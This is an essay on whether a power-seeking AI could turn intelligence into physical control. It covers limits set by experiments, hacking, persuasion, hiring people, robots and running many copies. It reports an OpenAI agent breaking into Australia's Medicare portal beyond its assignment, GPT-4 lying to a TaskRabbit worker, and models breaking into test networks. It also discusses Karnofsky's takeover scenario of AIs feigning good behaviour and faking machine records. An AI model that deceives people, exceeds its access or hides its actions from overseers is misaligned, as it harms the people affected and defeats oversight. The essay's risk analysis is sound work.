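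The post makes an exception for games. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, took only days to surpass what people had learned about Go over centuries. It could play as many practice games against itself as it needed, and because the rules of Go fully define the game, it could learn as much from those games as from real ones.

Kevin Kelly had made a similar argument in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that no amount of thought speeds up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, which can't be sped up in the same way.

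A commenter on *Limits to Learning* objects that intelligence affects how fast one learns. The author agrees that a better thinker learns more from the same data, but expects diminishing returns. *Limits to Learning* asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. Most people would probably take the papers, but that is weak evidence that experiment matters more than intelligence, because the papers would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their experiments.

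Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. Stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit (a single yes or no) per second. After seven weeks, the 4.2 million bits form a picture, and people have ten years to think about it before the next picture arrives. From a few such pictures, they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

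Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But repeated halving narrows them down very quickly. Suppose there are a million possible explanations and exactly one is right. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 tests on average. Someone who can design each test so that half the remaining explanations predict a yes and half predict a no will need only 20, because 2^20 is just over a million.

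Such tests may be hard to arrange. A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that a webcam can't show that masses attract each other. Two apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Two apples that fall side by side without moving together even look like evidence against attraction. To measure the pull between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, an extremely sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. The apple and the grass in titotal's example pictures were computer graphics, so no viewer could have learned about real gravity from them.

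Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have the theory in mind, not that it would be sure the theory was right. But an agent that wants to use a theory has to know whether it is right. titotal agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. So both sides can accept that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, but how many fewer remains open.

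### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate an answer. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, first splits an agent's competence into three parts:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

*I*, *K* and *C* are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The first term is what an agent achieves by applying intelligence to what it knows. The second is what it achieves by following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third is what it achieves through control alone, as when a mediocre ruler inherits a police state.

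Suppose an agent scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.1 for control. Its competence is 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.175. Doubling its intelligence raises this to 0.2, but doubling its control raises it to 0.35. Control is a factor in every term, so doubling it must double the total, and the larger increase isn't evidence that control matters more. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law.

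The more interesting part of the model is about discovery. An agent chooses which of many ideas to test, and a share *r* of them are productive. With probability *b*, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. So its chance of testing a productive idea is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

Luuk compares a very intelligent agent, with a *b* of 0.9, with an ordinary one, with a *b* of 0.1:

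| Share of ideas that are productive (*r*) | Chance of success per test, *b* = 0.9 | Chance of success per test, *b* = 0.1 | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 10.1% | 8.9 times |

If half of all ideas work, someone picking at random will soon find one that does, so intelligence makes little difference. It matters more when good ideas are rare. But the speed-up never exceeds 9, because as the chance of a random pick succeeding approaches zero, the speed-up approaches the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

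The 9 therefore comes from the choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent, and nobody has measured this number for people. Luuk also simulated an agent with a *b* of 0.0009, and the very intelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast.

The model also assumes that *b* stays the same however hard the problem is, so an ordinary agent finds the best idea one time in ten whether it chooses from twenty ideas or from the 10^33 molecules that, by one estimate Luuk cites, might be worth considering as drugs. That can't be right for people. Suppose instead that each agent has a filter that keeps all the good ideas but also lets through some bad ones, 1 in 100 of them for the ordinary agent and 1 in 10,000 for the cleverer one. If one idea in ten is good, the cleverer agent is only about 9% faster. If one in a million is good, the ordinary agent needs about 10,000 tests to find it and the cleverer one about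 100. The cleverer agent's speedup still has a ceiling, but it is now 100 times, and a better filter would raise it.

### Fast tests and slow tests

Luuk also simulated whole research programmes. Each had 100 real ideas, of which the agent already knew ten, and nine useless ideas for every real one. Agents could test some ideas only after confirming others. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test 100. These are the average times agents took to make every discovery open to them:

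| | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Even an agent that always chose perfectly took about 96 times as long with physical tests. Most of the increase came from each test taking 100 times as long, though the physical problems were also somewhat harder. Such an agent wastes almost no tests, but it still has to run about nine, and more intelligence can't reduce that number.

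Luuk uses results like these to argue against the idea that an AI could leap ahead within days. In two easy simulations, agents started with 70% of the knowledge and all tests were quick. With no useless ideas, the very intelligent agent finished in 12 units of time and the ordinary one in 22. With three useless ideas for every real one, the very intelligent agent took only slightly longer, at 13, while the ordinary one took 98. So intelligence gives a big advantage when most ideas fail, but in physical science, each test that a very intelligent agent still has to run is slow.

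This is a good argument against a takeover in days, but a lead that takes longer to develop can still matter. If each physical test took a week, the ordinary agent would need 88 weeks and the very intelligent one about ten. Over 20 years, that difference would add up to an enormous lead.

### What if a cleverer agent can change the tests?

In Luuk's model, intelligence (*b*) has a maximum of 1. An agent with a *b* of 1 is at most 12% faster than one with a *b* of 0.9, so greater intelligence adds little beyond that point. But even the perfect agent only chooses from a fixed list of ideas. A cleverer agent might think of an unlisted idea that makes half the steps unnecessary. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the way inventors combine earlier results.

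The model also fixes the length of each test, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". A cleverer agent might invent a quicker test. Luuk replies that the new test would need slow tests of its own before anyone could trust it. That is true, but the agent has to validate the new test only once, so it saves more time in a longer programme. Suppose the agent spends three slow tests, of 100 units each, on a method that makes all later tests ten times faster. A programme of nine tests then takes 390 units instead of 900, and a programme of 100 tests takes 1,300 instead of 10,000.

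Agents can also run tests in parallel. When one idea in ten is productive, the ordinary agent's tests succeed 19% of the time. If it runs ten independent tests at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81^10, or 88%, close to the very intelligent agent's 91% with a single test. Having many laboratories can therefore make up for a lack of intelligence, but it helps less when each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent could test the follow-up to every possible result in advance, but nine steps with two possible results each would then take 511 tests instead of nine. As Luuk points out, testing on that scale also takes money and permission, so the agent would already need a good deal of control.

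Simulation can replace some physical tests. Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem (how to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) within hours and then orders world-changing proteins by post. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. But AlphaFold could do this only after learning from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over some 50 years.

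These improvements multiply. An agent that wastes nine times fewer tests and runs each one ten times faster will finish a long programme about 90 times sooner. Luuk's floor would still exist but be much lower, and we can't determine how low from the model.

### How fast is AI where no physical test is needed?

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field without physical tests, and it advanced extremely fast in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came exactly six months after OpenAI's counterexample to a 1946 conjecture. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

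Much of this progress came from rapid, computerized trial and error. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) describes the search that led to the Navier–Stokes proof. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of those results, however, came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

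Checking was quick as well. OpenAI translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours. Independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within about a day, despite its length. Finding that proof took much longer. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

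These results fit *Limits to Learning* better than one might expect, because its exception for Go applies to any field where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky draws a similar line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes AI research. Williams raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

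Luuk says a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds it into a working system. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is an important qualification because other people have already built the systems. In 2022, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE, an encryption method that the US standards agency was considering. Their program recovered a secret key in about an hour on one processor core. If banks had been using SIKE, this mathematical discovery would have let an attacker read their messages without any new physical experiment.

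### How fast is AI where tests take time?

Drug development is at the other extreme. Luuk estimates that making a new molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

The thinking needed to develop a vaccine can take very little time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so even an instant design would have saved only two days. In the final trial, 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught Covid. But vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and money and urgency shortened the testing a great deal without any increase in intelligence.

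AI has sped up the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug. It had a candidate after about 18 months, having tested fewer than 80 molecules. Getting results from a trial in 71 patients then took more than three years.

| Work | Time to find a candidate | Time to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours |
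| Riemann hypothesis proof | Months | About a day |
| Moderna's Covid vaccine | 2 days | 11 months |
| Insilico's lung drug | About 18 months | Over 3 years, up to a 71-patient trial |

AI could also save time by choosing drugs that fail less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of these drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests the more important question of whether a drug works, only about 40% passed, which is close to the usual rate. The sample was small, and the drugs came from much weaker AI systems than those of 2026.

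Automated laboratories can shorten tests when the materials react quickly, but running more tests helps little if the laboratory misreads the results. In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool described a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as good at producing hydrogen from water as the one it started with. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the compounds was new, mostly because the laboratory had misidentified what it made.

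In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that slow experiments will limit AI at first, but that it will gradually find ways around many of these delays, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He thinks much of the progress in biology comes from about one major new tool or technique a year, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could find them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.

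One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, yet took another 25 years to see that they could use it for editing. But in 1987, researchers had seen only strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that these belonged to an immune system, and the editing method followed within about five years. Cleverer scientists would still have needed the right experiments, though they might well have run them sooner.

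Amodei sells AI and has an interest in optimism, but his general view that intelligence can change how experiments work, given time, is more plausible than either extreme. How much that delay protects people from a power-seeking system depends on whether the system needs new physical discoveries. Luuk accepts that existing knowledge may be enough for a catastrophe. If so, the system wouldn't need to wait for experiments, and its main problem would be getting the means to act on what it knows.

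## What can an AI system act through without a body?

An AI system has no hands, but it can control the many machines that already respond to electronic commands, email instructions to workers, and pay people to do physical tasks. What it can do depends on which computers, people and robots it can reach, and on whether they keep following its instructions once somebody objects.

### Computers

An AI agent uses a computer in a loop. A program gives the model a description of the screen or the result of the last command, the model writes the next command, and the program carries it out. An agent can do much of what an office worker does at a desk, including ordering goods and moving money. Its accounts and permissions are supposed to limit what it can do, but agents have already got past those limits.

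On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

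The agent needed no ambition to do this, since non-public data would presumably have helped with its assignment. The case fits the idea that agents seek access because it is useful for other goals. But the agent gained information rather than much power, because a statistics portal doesn't handle medical payments.

People reacted far more slowly than the agent acted. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tips, and staff first looked at it a day and a half later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

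Other companies had similar incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Officials had seen no great rise in attacks by criminals up to September, but they had by 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found AI-assisted attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without AI. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, their activity was easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

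A week later, the NCSC updated this view. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model released in the second half of 2026, never broke in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success as $168. The NCSC now thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, and expects freely available models to catch up during 2027.

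The test had no security team watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. It therefore shows that the models can get in, but not that they could stay in once someone noticed. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. But in the Medicare case, the Australian agency seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI, which is a reason not to rely on detection.

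Breaking into computers can disrupt large physical systems, though building such systems takes more than software. In 2021, criminals got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down, and filling stations ran out of fuel. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but investigators later seized more than half of it.

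### Persuading people

An AI system without a body might persuade people to do physical tasks for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI models change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

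| Persuader | Shift in agreement, on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |
| AI models limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

The debaters were well placed to win. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

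The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write rather than from deeper insight into human minds. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Models held to a human pace made only about 12 claims and tied with the coached debaters, who were very skilled. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

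The models also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by 21. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

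*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments that leading models are also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In all these studies, however, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. To change minds outside a study, a system would first have to get people talking about the right subject.

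In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot much like the commercial ones for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A broader three-question scale showed a tiny effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

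The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. A passing mention was also much less persuasive than a whole conversation. Users who got more than twice as many of the covert arguments were no more persuaded, but they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less keen to go on using it.

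The gap between 1 and 21 is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while the effect of the covert arguments had up to eight weeks to fade. A hidden aim also worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. With instructions to be positive, the chatbot moved opinion about half as much as the open conversation on basic income did, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

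These results make it doubtful that an AI could quietly change a whole electorate's mind. But the jailed engineer needed only one guard, and an AI system might likewise need only one employee with the right password. We can't learn much about that case from either study, because changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small loss, whereas an employee who breaks the rules can lose their job.

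But an AI could ask many people. If one employee in a thousand would agree to help, it would almost certainly find one within 5,000 conversations. If one in ten would instead report the request, however, the chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. Becoming ten times as persuasive would raise that chance only to 9%, so the AI would gain more from choosing people who won't report it. The calculation also assumes that someone acts on the first report.

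### Paying people

Paying people is simpler, because a worker doesn't have to share the customer's aims or even know that the customer is a machine. In 2023, researchers testing GPT-4 had it hire someone on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. GPT-4 did need a researcher to operate the browser on its instructions.

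Later agents have run small businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude manage a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and paid Andon's staff to restock the shelves. It also lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Newer models made the shop mostly profitable later that year. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar setup in its newsroom, journalists used forged documents to convince the agent that everything should be free, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

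In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent the lease of a shop in San Francisco. The agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to hire. The company remained their legal employer, so the agent directed them through an institution that people had set up for it. An agent could find freelancers without such help if it had money and a bank account that stayed open. The San Francisco case shows that AI systems can already direct human workers on a small scale, but it does not show an agent keeping a workforce after its owners wanted it to stop.

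### How capable are robots?

Robots would let an AI system act without anyone's consent, but most can do very little. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A typical industrial robot repeats a few movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, in a space that engineers have arranged around it.

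A humanoid robot could in principle use tools and buildings made for people. Research firms estimate that between 13,000 and 18,000 were shipped in 2025, many of them to laboratories, schools and shows. Humanoid robots have quickly become better at running. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the fastest robot took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, the winning robot finished in about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance.

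Manual work has proved harder to automate. The robot maker Figure reported that its machines loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Its target was to place over 99% of the parts correctly in each shift. That accuracy is good for one simple job, but a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step repair only 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household chores, the winning system scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores.

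Driverless taxis are a better sign of what AI can do with a machine. By mid-2025, cars run by the American company Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. But they still relied on infrastructure that people maintained. When a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights that December, some of the cars stopped in the road and blocked other traffic.

### Could AI systems keep going without people?

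Computers need constant maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of these interruptions. Restarting a chip cures many faults, but even if each of these 220 had ruined a chip and nobody had replaced any, losing half of the chips at that rate would have taken between seven and eight years. Without people to run the grid, the electricity would fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel, repairs and operators, and the diesel that data centres keep for emergencies usually lasts days.

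Making new chips is harder still. The most advanced ones require machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many of them from specialised suppliers who depend on suppliers of their own. Nobody knows the minimum number of people needed to keep this supply chain running, but it is far larger than a data centre's staff.

An AI system could therefore become able to cause enormous harm long before it could operate without people. An attack on a power grid only has to succeed once, but running the grid requires getting thousands of things right every day. A system with the goal of continuing to run would have a strong reason not to kill or disable the people who supply its electricity, at least until it could replace them.

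An AI system's dependence on people gives them some protection, but only if the system cares about its own future and judges its needs correctly. A person could also use the system to cause harm. And a system could need people without obeying them, just as the Spaniards in Mexico depended on local farmers for food but still ruled them. If it could keep people working for it through pay, threats or authority they had given it, it wouldn't need robots to replace them before it took control, so dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom.

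### How fast could robots multiply?

How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly robots could take over physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how this could happen fast in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI systems would direct human workers, for example by telling an untrained person through an earpiece how to fix a pump. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots would take over the manual work, including building more robots and factories. They estimate that such an economy, with existing physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, could double in size about once a year.

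Even at that speed, a lot depends on how many robots there are at the start. These are the times it would take to reach a billion, which is somewhat fewer than a third of the world's workers:

| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | If each doubling takes one year | If each doubling takes three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 15.6 | 16 years | 47 years |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 years | 30 years |
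| 100 million | 3.3 | 3 years | 10 years |

Converting car factories could provide a quicker start. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and a car weighs about as much as 20 humanoid robots. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, companies use superhuman AI to help convert car plants and are making a million robots a month in 2028.

But weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A humanoid robot needs dozens of small motors and precise gears, and a car factory isn't equipped to produce them. Wartime conversions also took longer than people tend to remember. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with government money and an experienced workforce, but didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Elon Musk aimed for Tesla to build about 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The company fell far short, and Musk said Chinese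 limits on magnet exports had affected production.

The supply of everything that robots are made from also has to double every year. If robot assembly doubles every year but chip plants take three years to build, the supply of chips will soon limit robot production. AI could shorten some of these delays by designing robots that use fewer scarce parts, but the new designs would need physical tests.

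A billion robots also wouldn't replace people if their hands weren't good enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that training robots mostly on video won't give them human dexterity, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and video doesn't record what they feel. He may be wrong about how much touch matters, since people do delicate work in thick gloves. But a shortfall in dexterity would show in work like repairing power lines and chip machines.

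The doubts make a workforce of a billion robots unlikely within five years, though it is much less unlikely within twenty. New skills could spread far faster than the robots themselves. Once one robot has learned to replace a transformer, its maker can copy the software to every robot of the same model within hours, but it still has to build each additional robot in a factory.

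## Do many copies of one AI work as a population?

An extra copy of an AI system, unlike an extra robot, needs only chips to run on. Raising and training a human engineer takes about twenty years, while a company with spare chips can start another thousand AI engineers within minutes. The number of copies therefore depends on how much people spend on hardware, as the AI forecaster Carl Shulman explains in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. He adds that a company can use extra chips to train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one.

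### How many copies could run at once?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a certain amount of computation. So the number of copies that can run at once is

copies = available operations per second / (operations per token × tokens per second per copy).

With 10^21 operations a second, 2 × 10^12 operations per token and 10 tokens a second per copy, the answer is 50 million.

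We can replace these round numbers with better ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, which can each do about 10^15 operations a second. Together that is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second, and the total has grown since. For writing speed, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, an average of about 19 tokens a second per agent, including any time spent waiting.

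The computation per token is harder to estimate. A model needs roughly two operations for each weight it uses, but the leading companies don't publish the size of their models, so the table covers a range of sizes. The last column allows for chips running far below full speed, since they often wait for data from memory and also have to process whatever the agents read.

| Weights used per token | Copies at full speed | Copies at 10% of full speed |
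| --- | --- | --- |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 11 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 405 billion (the largest Llama 3) | 970 million | 97 million |
| 1 trillion (a guess for a very large model) | 390 million | 39 million |

The world's AI chips could run between tens of millions and a billion agents. But many companies and governments share those chips, and paying customers already use most of them. A system that got hold of 1% of the chips could run between about 400,000 and 11 million copies. Each could work around the clock, about four times the hours of a full-time employee.

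### Could numbers alone be enough?

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argued that many copies of one AI could work as a population. He assumed an AI that could do only what a skilled person can do from a computer at home, whereas Bostrom and others had worried about a single system that outthinks everyone. He supposed that training the AI would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations per second. The chips that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so their owner could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

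Those copies could earn money, rent more chips and run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. People could switch off the servers, but he expects the AIs to behave well until they have servers that nobody can easily switch off. They might get these by having human allies rent property for them, or by faking the records of what a company's own machines are doing.

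Karnofsky was imagining 2036, and training runs are still much smaller than the one he described. Epoch AI estimated that the largest up to mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. By his method, that much computing would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But companies have also bought enormous numbers of chips to serve customers, so the total stock of chips is now a better guide to how many copies could run than any one training run.

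Models also started to think for longer before answering, which makes each copy's work more expensive. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model cost roughly $3,000 per task on its most expensive setting. But a copy can be far cheaper to use. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, or about $10 a session.

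The bigger change is that teams of agents now exist, so we can check two of Karnofsky's assumptions. One is that a million copies are worth about as much as a million skilled people. The other, which he openly takes as a premise, is that they would work together against humans. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to him by a self-described non-specialist, agrees that a takeover is plausible but disputes that it depends on such large numbers.

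### What happens when copies make the same mistakes?

If 1,000 people guess the weight of an ox, many of their errors cancel out, and the average is usually better than a typical guess. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose *n* estimates are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of *p*. Averaging them reduces the expected squared error to (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*)/*n* of its original size, compared with 1/*n* for independent estimates. So they are worth only

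*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*p*)

independent estimates. This is the same idea as effective population size, and it gives very low numbers:

| Correlation (*p*) | 10 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Most that any number can count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent voters with the same abilities would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed,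 they were wrong 9% of the time.

Simulated panels of people did better, counting as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters. But this comparison is unfair to the models, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. On another test, where the answers didn't depend on a vote, the models still counted as only 2.0 independent voters.

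These were different models, and copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike. Improving the models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. This may be because the easy mistakes disappear first, leaving the ones that all models tend to make.

Shared errors matter most when nobody can check the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. If the task had been to write mathematical proofs, a program like Lean could have picked out a correct one whenever any model produced it.

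Shared weaknesses also make copies poor at checking one another's work and help anyone who wants to fool an AI system. The forged documents that journalists used on the newsroom shop's agent would probably have worked on a thousand copies of it.

Users can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions or tools. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents set up differently could do as well as 16 identical ones. When eight agents debated school mathematics problems, giving them different personas raised their score from 75% to 86%. The models were small and several years old, so stronger ones may gain less.

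### When does adding agents help?

Workers can gain from dividing up a job even if they all make the same mistakes. Adam Smith's pin-makers could have been identical and still have gained from each doing a different step.

In Carlini's project, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can carry out. Working in parallel helped while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, but it stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one huge test. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that different agents found different bugs.

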